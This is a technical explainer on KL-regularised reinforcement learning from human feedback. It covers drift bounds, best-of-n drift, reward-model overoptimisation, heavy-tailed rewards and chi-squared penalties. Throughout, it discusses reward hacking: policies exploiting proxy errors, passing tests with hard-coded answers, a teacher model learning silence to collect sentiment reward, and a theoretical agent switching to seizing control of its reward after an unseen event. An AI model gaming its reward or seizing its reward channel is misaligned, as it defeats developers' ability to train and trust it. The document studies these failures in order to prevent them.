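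If the base policy's rewards are exactly normal, the tilted distribution reaches this limit. Its mean reward is σ²/beta above the base policy's, and its drift is σ²/(2 beta²). With σ = 1, beta = 0.5 gives a gain of 2 for 2 nats, and beta = 0.25 gives a gain of 4 for 8 nats. No training algorithm can do better at the same drift. The limit depends only on how the base policy's rewards are distributed, and it does not hold when they are heavy-tailed.

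The constant σ is not always the standard deviation. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the base policy succeeds one time in a hundred. The standard deviation is about 0.1, and reaching full reliability takes 4.6 nats of drift. Putting 0.1 into the formula would limit the gain to 0.30, although the actual gain is 0.99. For any reward between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is safe and gives a limit of √(K/2). The example with answers A to D comes close to this limit at beta = 1. Its drift of 0.111 nats produces a gain of 0.231, and the limit is 0.236.

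A developer can use the bound to check measurements. If a learned reward with σ = 1 appears to rise by 3 at a drift of 2 nats, either the drift measurement is wrong or the tails are heavier than assumed. A run that gains 1.5 at 8 nats has obtained three eighths of the maximum gain at that drift. The rest of the drift may come from changes in wording that don't affect the reward, or the optimiser may not have found the best policy for that drift.

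The bound applies to whichever reward the developer puts into it, but training pushes only the proxy reward towards its bound. Mroueh shows that the gain in gold reward falls short of its bound when the proxy increasingly overestimates the gold reward as the policy drifts from the base model.

### Best-of-n drift

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It involves no training, but the distribution of answers that users see still drifts from the base policy's.

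If no two answers tie and no single answer is very probable, we can calculate this drift from percentiles. Let u be an answer's reward percentile under the base policy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For one random answer, u is uniform. The best of n answers has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats. For normally distributed rewards, the table compares the average gain from best-of-n sampling with the limit σ√(2K).

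| n | drift (nats) | average gain | limit at that drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34σ | 2.52σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |

Best-of-n sampling obtains over 90% of the possible gain in every row, so it is a demanding yardstick for a trained policy.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample has two equally probable answers, one better than the other. Always giving the better answer is a drift of log 2, or 0.693 nats, and best-of-n can't exceed that however large n becomes. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

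The error comes from repeated answers. If the base policy gives no answer a probability above δ, the formula overstates the drift by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ = 0.00001, that is less than 0.005 nats, so the formula works well for long free-form answers. It works badly for short answers and for checkers, which give many answers the same score. If the base policy succeeds half the time and best-of-16 picks randomly among the correct answers, the true drift is again about 0.693 nats.

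Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses ε, the base policy's probability for the chosen answer. Writing q = (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance that n draws all miss that answer, the estimate is

$$q\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big)+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}.$$

It approaches the usual formula when ε is tiny and −log ε when repeats are almost certain. The researchers conjecture that its average never falls below the true drift. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with the conjecture.

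### Gold and proxy rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiments

Gao and colleagues used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward, because human ratings are too expensive for tracing how the gold reward changes over a wide range of drift. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

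They then optimised each proxy in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, mostly using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The gold reward first rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the fitted gold curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. In the reinforcement learning fits, a single value of a worked for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

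The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using experiments up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested it in an experiment with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve predicted the new gold rewards well. The reinforcement learning curve has weaker support because the researchers had already seen the full range of data when they chose its form. It also has an infinite slope at zero drift, so it probably fails there.

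Gao and colleagues offer an interpretation of the two constants. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy reward then also selects for noise. If the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, each extra unit of proxy reward brings only 0.75 units of gold reward. This noise lowers the slope, and hence a, but the gold reward would still rise forever. The term with b captures the errors that eventually make the gold reward fall, which the researchers attribute mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length.

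With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data did not change the gold reward, but one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

The experiments used one family of models and one kind of task, although the researchers saw visually similar results in a web-browsing setting. The gold model could also have errors that a policy might exploit, and the design can't detect these.

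### Finding the peak by calculus

Some invented coefficients show how the fitted curves behave. For best-of-n sampling, let a = 1 and b = 0.2. The slope of d(a − bd) is a − 2bd, which is zero at

$$d=\frac{a}{2b}=2.5,\qquad K=d^2=6.25\text{ nats},\qquad R=\frac{a^2}{4b}=1.25.$$

(A figure caption in Gao and colleagues' paper labels a/2b as the maximum gold score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

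For reinforcement learning, let a = 1 and b = 0.4. The slope of d(a − b log d) is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

$$d=e^{a/b-1}=e^{1.5}=4.48,\qquad K=20.1\text{ nats},\qquad R=b\,d=1.79.$$

The position of this peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. Raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from 20.1 to 7.4 nats and lowers the gold gain from 1.79 to 1.36. A small error in coefficients fitted to early checkpoints can therefore produce a large error in the predicted stopping point.

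Both curves are fairly flat near the top. With the original coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve reaches 1.68 at 9 nats, which is 94% of the maximum gain with 45% of the drift at the peak. Stopping somewhat early therefore gives up little reward and leaves the model closer to the base policy.

Collecting fresh ratings can move the peak. Gao and colleagues consider splitting the distance d into k equal rounds and training a new proxy for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward rises by bd log k. With the invented coefficients and d = 4.48, two rounds would raise it from 1.79 to 3.04. They did not test this calculation, and it probably overstates the benefit when a later proxy is less accurate or a round is very short.

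### The penalty as early stopping

Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty. When they varied the penalty coefficient in separate runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller drift, so it affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping an unpenalised run sooner.

The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given drift. This widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards, so the researchers dropped the penalty from their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits each update, which somewhat restrained the runs without a penalty.

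Tang and Munos found a similar improvement in their experiments on mathematics, where a larger beta let the policy reach the same training reward at a lower KL. Their reward checked the final answer, so gains were more likely to be real. The penalty may therefore do more than early stopping when the reward is accurate, but a result on training reward does not establish that the penalty helps on new problems.

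Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, report a clearer practical advantage for the KL penalty. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models soon overoptimised, whatever the size of the bonus. With a KL penalty, the 2.8B and 6.9B models stayed stable at that rate. In principle, a developer could have stopped the entropy-bonus runs early, but a rapid decline leaves few checkpoints to choose from.

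### Comparing different methods and models

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to reach overoptimisation. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the base policy, and its KL grows only with log n. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the previous policy, so changes that raise the KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward can accumulate. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

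For these reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much two different algorithms have optimised. A PPO policy at 10 nats is not necessarily more overoptimised than a best-of-n policy at 5 nats. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

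This similarity suggests a check that takes little compute and can be run before training. A developer can draw a few thousand answers per prompt from the base policy, score them with both rewards, and calculate the average proxy and gold rewards of best-of-n for many values of n. If the gold reward starts to fall once the proxy reward passes a certain value, a trained policy that reaches that value deserves close inspection. The warning is only rough, because the gold reward peaks at different heights under best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

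A drift limit that works for one model may not work for another either. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found that performance peaked at almost the same KL. But in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, the 6.9B model with a KL penalty stayed stable while using only a small KL budget, and they conclude that effective budgets vary with model size. Without the penalty, the 1B and 6.9B models trained more stably than the 2.8B model. The lack of a steady trend with size may be due to chance, because they ran each configuration with only one random seed.

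### Direct preference methods

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), learn from preference data without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the tilted distribution so that beta times the log ratio of policy to reference probabilities serves as the reward. It then trains the policy to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher implied reward than the rejected one. Training uses a fixed dataset and needs no new samples from the policy.

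Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also found overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of beta. Their gold reward was the win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs with a small beta, which allows more drift, often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

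Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as their reinforcement learning curve. The results therefore support the view that win rates rise and then fall with drift, but they do not show which of these two formulas is better.

The smallest model reached much higher KL and overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues had found little effect of policy size, perhaps because they kept the proxy fixed. In DPO the policy also acts as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better proxy. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same beta and was less prone to overoptimisation.

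Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to gaps in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one judgement that the first answer is better than the second and one that it is worse. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two answers minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that puts all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has rated. We can't tell from a low training loss which policy the model has learned. In the experiments, neither the loss nor accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate well, so a direct method needs a separate gold reward as much as PPO does.

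### How much drift the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues showed that more comparisons improve the gold reward, but they found no clean law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, finding that the achievable gold gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift budget.

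Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The part of the limit that depends on K is the square-root law, with the same derivation. The part that depends on M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so on average the policy can't do better than choosing the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws gives the limit

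$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If p = 0.01, then 30,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.58σ, which requires at least 6.4 nats of drift. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 4.17σ and the minimum drift needed to reach it to 8.7 nats. For a given number of comparisons, drifting further does not raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the drift budget grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimising the proxy. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so developers can't calculate a budget from the formula alone, but it is more useful for adjusting one that has already worked. Ten times as much data adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, under the upper limit. To prove that the scaling is achievable, the researchers use a procedure that compares all pairs within a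 small set of answers, and this gains only half as much, or 1.15 nats. A developer whose gold reward peaked at 6 nats could therefore look for the new peak between about 7 and 8.3 nats.

The experiments updated Gao and colleagues' design. The gold scores came from the reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers drew 8,192 answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain as they varied n in best-of-n sampling. They also reweighted the same answers according to the tilted distribution.

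For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) fit remained good for the larger proxies and for tilting. It was slightly worse when noise changed about a third of the labels.

The evidence is strong for logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. A line in log M explained 99.0% in the same test and fitted slightly better for the 0.6B proxy with noisy labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is nearly linear in log M, so the two are hard to tell apart. The tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

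The advice on budgets concerns the drift at which the gold reward peaks, but the fits describe how high it peaks. The researchers selected and reweighted existing answers but did not train any policies, and reinforcement learning usually uses more KL for the same gain. Gold rewards for the four prompts they examined were not exactly normally distributed and had a longer tail on the low side. The logarithm is a reasonable guide to how a budget should grow, but a developer still has to find the peak for their own model and training method.

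### Deciding when to stop

Gold scores are noisy, so a single lower score does not show that the peak has passed. If the gold difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1σ across prompts, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.05σ. The invented reinforcement learning curve differs by only 0.11σ between 9 and 20 nats, which a test with 400 prompts would barely detect. A workable rule is to stop after two successive checkpoints fall more than two standard errors below the best one. The developer should then return to the earliest checkpoint whose gold reward is within the noise of the best, and confirm the choice on new prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is.

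Results also vary between runs. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plotted reward on held-out prompts against final KL for many penalty strengths, and the points did not form a smooth curve, which the paper attributes to statistical noise in training. Comparing two penalties therefore requires several seeds for each.

Human ratings may arrive too slowly to stop a run in progress. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop. On Llama 2 7B, this gave a higher win rate than a standard KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. The paper attributes the difference to the penalty restricting the policy throughout training, even while the proxy reward is still a good guide.

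Drift is also informative when the reward does not improve. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), which trains models that pass text through the same layers several times, the KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on school mathematics problems. In an unsuccessful run on harder problems, it reached only 0.003, and the gradients were about a sixth as large. In four further runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL was still near 0.0002 after as many as 421 updates. The policy had hardly changed in those runs, so they could not show whether the tasks were too hard.

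The table lists common patterns and a likely explanation for each. Rewards are averages over prompts outside the training set unless otherwise noted in the row.

| proxy reward | gold reward | drift | likely explanation | next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat | flat | near zero | the policy is hardly moving | check gradient size, learning rate and beta |
| rising | rising | rising steadily | training is improving the answers | continue, and keep every checkpoint |
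| rising | flat | rising | the proxy has little useful information left | stop, or collect new comparisons |
| rising | falling | rising | overoptimisation | return to the best earlier checkpoint |
| rising on training prompts only | flat | rising | the policy has learned answers to particular prompts | add prompts or stop |
| flat | flat | rising | changes unrelated to the reward, or a faulty penalty gradient | read samples, inspect a per-token drift map and test the gradient |
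| falling suddenly | falling suddenly | jumping | unstable updates or a software fault | restore a checkpoint and compare the sampling and training programs |
| rising beyond σ√(2K) | any | small | wrong reference, wrong σ or heavy-tailed rewards | measure drift from the base policy again and read the highest-scoring answers |

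## Why a small measured drift can still allow reward hacking

Developers often treat low drift as a sign of safety because they expect a policy close to an acceptable base policy to behave acceptably too. A small KL divergence limits how often the trained policy can do things that the base policy almost never does. If the base policy produces some kind of output once in a billion samples, a policy with a drift of 0.15 nats can produce it at most about 1% of the time, and a policy with a drift of 10 nats at most slightly more than half the time. But the KL does not depend on how much reward or harm each output brings, and a small KL gives little protection if the base policy already assigns too much probability to bad behaviour.

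### Heavy-tailed rewards

In the earlier gibberish example, training raised the frequency of a nonsense string from once in a billion samples to 1%, with a drift of only about 0.15 nats. If a reward model scores ordinary text near zero but gives that string 10,000, the mean proxy reward rises by 100. For normally distributed rewards, the square-root bound that Aouad and colleagues derive limits the gain at that drift to 0.55 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion reward is only about six standard deviations above the mean, so moving 1% of outputs there would raise the mean by about 0.06 standard deviations.

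Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean reward above M and a drift below ε. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e<sup>−tx</sup> for every positive t.

The proof raises the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t and scales down the rest. Each of the favoured outputs is worth more than t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The drift is at most about

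$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(r>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the drift falls towards zero as t rises. If the tail in the example follows a power law, a reward above 100 million has a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Moving one output in a million into that region adds 100 to the mean, as before, but produces less than 0.00003 nats of drift. If the tail instead fell as e<sup>−t</sup>, the same change would produce about 100 nats.

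Heavy tails also leave the tilted distribution undefined, because the sum Z that normalises it is infinite at every beta. The penalised objective therefore has no finite maximum.

The theorem covers language models because each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished answer. A model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its reward is bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

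Policies with small drift and high proxy reward need not give better answers. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of a light-tailed true quality and a heavy-tailed error. As the drift shrinks to zero, the average quality can't end up above the base policy's, even if the proxy reward grows without limit. Changing the optimisation method may not help. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting only outputs with very high proxy rewards also leaves average quality unchanged, because almost all of those outputs score highly due to error.

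The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A run that samples a few million answers will probably never produce an output with a probability of one in a billion, so it can't reinforce one. Kwa and colleagues think that maximising reward minus a KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and drift, and possibly quality too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on drift. Once the proxy reward is very large, a policy can give up some quality with little loss of reward and use the drift this saves for more extreme errors. They illustrate this with a toy model but do not prove it.

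### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were approximately normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavy tail, although a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light one.

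Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also used a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling would rate highly. The best sequence scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would drift by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by 0.026 points. Keeping only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs would cause the same drift and raise the average far more.

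On this evidence, these two models are not prone to the extreme failure described in the theorem. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not guarantee a light-tailed error.

Light tails are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps improving as beta falls towards zero if error and quality are both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of quality. Yet the gold rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on quality, and they give an example in which this breaks the guarantee. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, but it makes random errors, with a standard deviation of two, on answers within one standard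 deviation of average quality and no errors on the rest. The highest proxy rewards then go almost entirely to answers in that range with large positive errors. As selection becomes stricter, average quality approaches one standard deviation above the mean, the top of the range, instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but answers near the top of the range need a smaller error to reach a high reward.)

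### Bounded and verifiable rewards

Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, an output that appears in 1% of samples can contribute at most 0.01 to the mean. The bound has to apply to each output's reward. If it is applied only after averaging, a policy could use a few extreme outputs to bring the result close to its upper limit while keeping its drift near zero.

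Clipping can distort the goal when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its rewards are clipped, the agent receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

Verifiable rewards are usually bounded, so a single extreme output can't dominate the average, but they can still be wrong. Suppose the base policy solves a programming problem properly 1% of the time and passes the tests with a hard-coded answer another 1% of the time. The checker gives both a reward of 1, so the tilted distribution keeps them equally probable at every beta. A policy that always passes, by either method, must drift by at least 3.9 nats, while one that always solves the problem properly must drift by at least 4.6. The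 penalty therefore slightly favours keeping the exploit. If the exploit's base probability were one in a billion, the tilted distribution would give it almost no probability, provided that proper solutions were common enough to earn the reward.

### A base policy that imitates people

This protection against rare exploits works only if the base policy gives them a very low probability. A pretrained model learns its probabilities by imitating human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an ideal imitator would give too much probability to things the people it imitates would never do.

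They first point out that a policy close in KL to a good imitator of a person may still be far from the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The KL from the person to the imitator, which is the direction that imitation training minimises, is only 0.01 nats. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator, but its KL from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

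The paper's main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the person. Each model is a program, and each extra bit of length halves its prior weight. Any program that predicts the person well has an altered version with an added instruction to maximise reward after some event E. If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so the data cannot favour either. The altered program has less weight only because it is Δ bits longer. The imitator therefore gives a total weight of at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> to programs that switch to maximising reward after E.

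An agent can exploit this by waiting for E and then pursuing reward in the same way. Its drift from the imitator over its whole lifetime is at most Δ log 2 nats, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the switch. If Δ is 100, the limit is about 69 nats, or less than 0.0001 nats per token over a million tokens. The extra bits cover descriptions of the event and the reward, a number that depends on how much reward the agent aims for, and a fixed amount of code for planning. The switch therefore takes few extra bits when the event and the reward are simple.

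More training data helps very little. It can rule out a switch after an event that has already occurred, but other simple events have not occurred yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

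The theorem is about an idealised imitator that no computer can run, and it shows only that a high-reward policy fits within the drift budget. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that can get near-maximum reward only by taking control of the reward.

### The silent teacher

To look for a similar effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral 8x7B to play a teacher in a conversation. The unmodified base model played the student and also served as the reference. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for more positive replies. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. Because a constant penalty was hard to tune, they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed drift budget per episode. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with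 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learned little.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which continued silence was probable under the base model. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the episode. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards silence but only moderately succeeded. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model to the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time.

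If a policy always adopts a behaviour that has a probability of one in 22,000 under the base model, its KL divergence from the base model is about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy drifted further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it.

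When the researchers lengthened the episodes but kept the total drift budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the drift per token was lower. Once the model has used the drift needed to switch to empty replies, a longer conversation contains more of them. They therefore advise developers to consider the total drift over an episode, not the average per token.

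The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviours that an imitator does not rule out. It does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, and the failure it observed, a silent teacher, is mild. Six small runs with one base model also can't show how often such amplification happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

### An imitator that asks for help

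Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. This imitator keeps the models of the person that remain plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one plausible model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.7 and 0.3. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1. These add up to 0.8, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

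If the true model of the person is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Drift from the imitator is then at least as large as drift from the person, so a limit on the first also holds for the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, so a policy that might take such an action has infinite drift. The true model stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for plausibility is low enough.

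Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Training several models and taking the lowest probability would be a rough approximation, but they hesitate to recommend it where a failure could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. Requests for help become rarer over time, but they may still be a serious drawback. The method could also prevent useful behaviour that no person has shown. (Some methods for image generators use uncertainty in a different way, to adjust the strength of the penalty.)

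### Small changes in actions, large changes in situations

An agent that acts over many steps can end up in very different situations even when its average drift per step is low. Suppose the base policy has a 0.1% chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, and training raises this to 1%. The drift is only 0.014 nats per step, but after 100 steps the base policy has made the mistake in 10% of episodes and the trained policy in 63%.

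The total KL over the episode gives a better warning than the average per step, because the total is an upper limit on the KL between the distributions of situations that the two policies reach at any given step, and the average is not guaranteed to be. Summed over the decisions up to the mistake, the KL is 0.89 nats on average.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares policies by their occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends on each state–action pair, with later steps counting for less. One of its examples is a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

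There is a proof that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that writes a single answer to a prompt, such a penalty is equivalent to one on the states the model reaches, because the whole answer counts as one action. The two penalties differ once an agent uses tools or holds a conversation over several turns.

### Chi-squared divergence

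Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y q(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}-1\right)^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]-1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. Chi-squared therefore penalises rare outputs far more. In the gibberish example, training makes the rare outputs ten million times as probable, which adds 0.16 nats to the KL and about 100,000 to the chi-squared.

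A limit on chi-squared divergence limits reward gains even when rewards are heavy-tailed, provided their variance is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain is at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. In the example, the rare outputs alone give the reward a variance of 10⁻⁹ × 10,000² = 0.1, so σ is 0.316. The chi-squared divergence is 100,000, so the gain can be at most 0.316 × √100,000 = 100, which matches the actual gain.

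Laidlaw and colleagues use the same inequality to link the proxy reward to the true one. Let ρ be their correlation over the state–action pairs that the base policy visits. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations, and let χ² compare the occupancy measures of the trained and base policies. If the trained policy visits only pairs that the base policy sometimes visits, then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

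With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 gives a lower limit of −0.125, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. In some environments the lower limit is never above zero, even though a better policy exists. A developer also has to estimate the correlation, which requires some trusted scores.

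### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments where unpenalised training led to reward hacking. In a traffic simulator, the proxy reward was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. The autonomous cars learned to block the slip roads, which kept the motorway moving but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The second environment was a pandemic simulator whose proxy ignored the political consequences of some decisions. The third was the insulin controller. In the fourth, a small reward model supplied the proxy reward for training a language model, and a larger one supplied the true reward. The fifth was a small grid where a robot earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato plant look watered.

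The occupancy measure is hard to compute directly, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the trained policy's state–action pairs from the base policy's. They used its output to estimate the probability ratio and adjust the reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. For the method that compares visited situations, it shows the better of two variants, one using states and the other state–action pairs.

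| environment | base policy | no penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited situations | chi-squared on visited situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

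Penalising visited states accounts for most of the improvement in the pandemic and glucose environments. In both, a chi-squared penalty on actions alone did no better than KL, and when the penalties were applied to visited states, KL did better than chi-squared for pandemic control. Chi-squared made the largest difference in the tomato grid. For the language model, its advantage over KL was 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, although the chi-squared runs varied less.

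These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the coefficients using the true reward, which a developer would not normally have. The results also depend on what the penalty compares. In the traffic simulator, the policy trained with the chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

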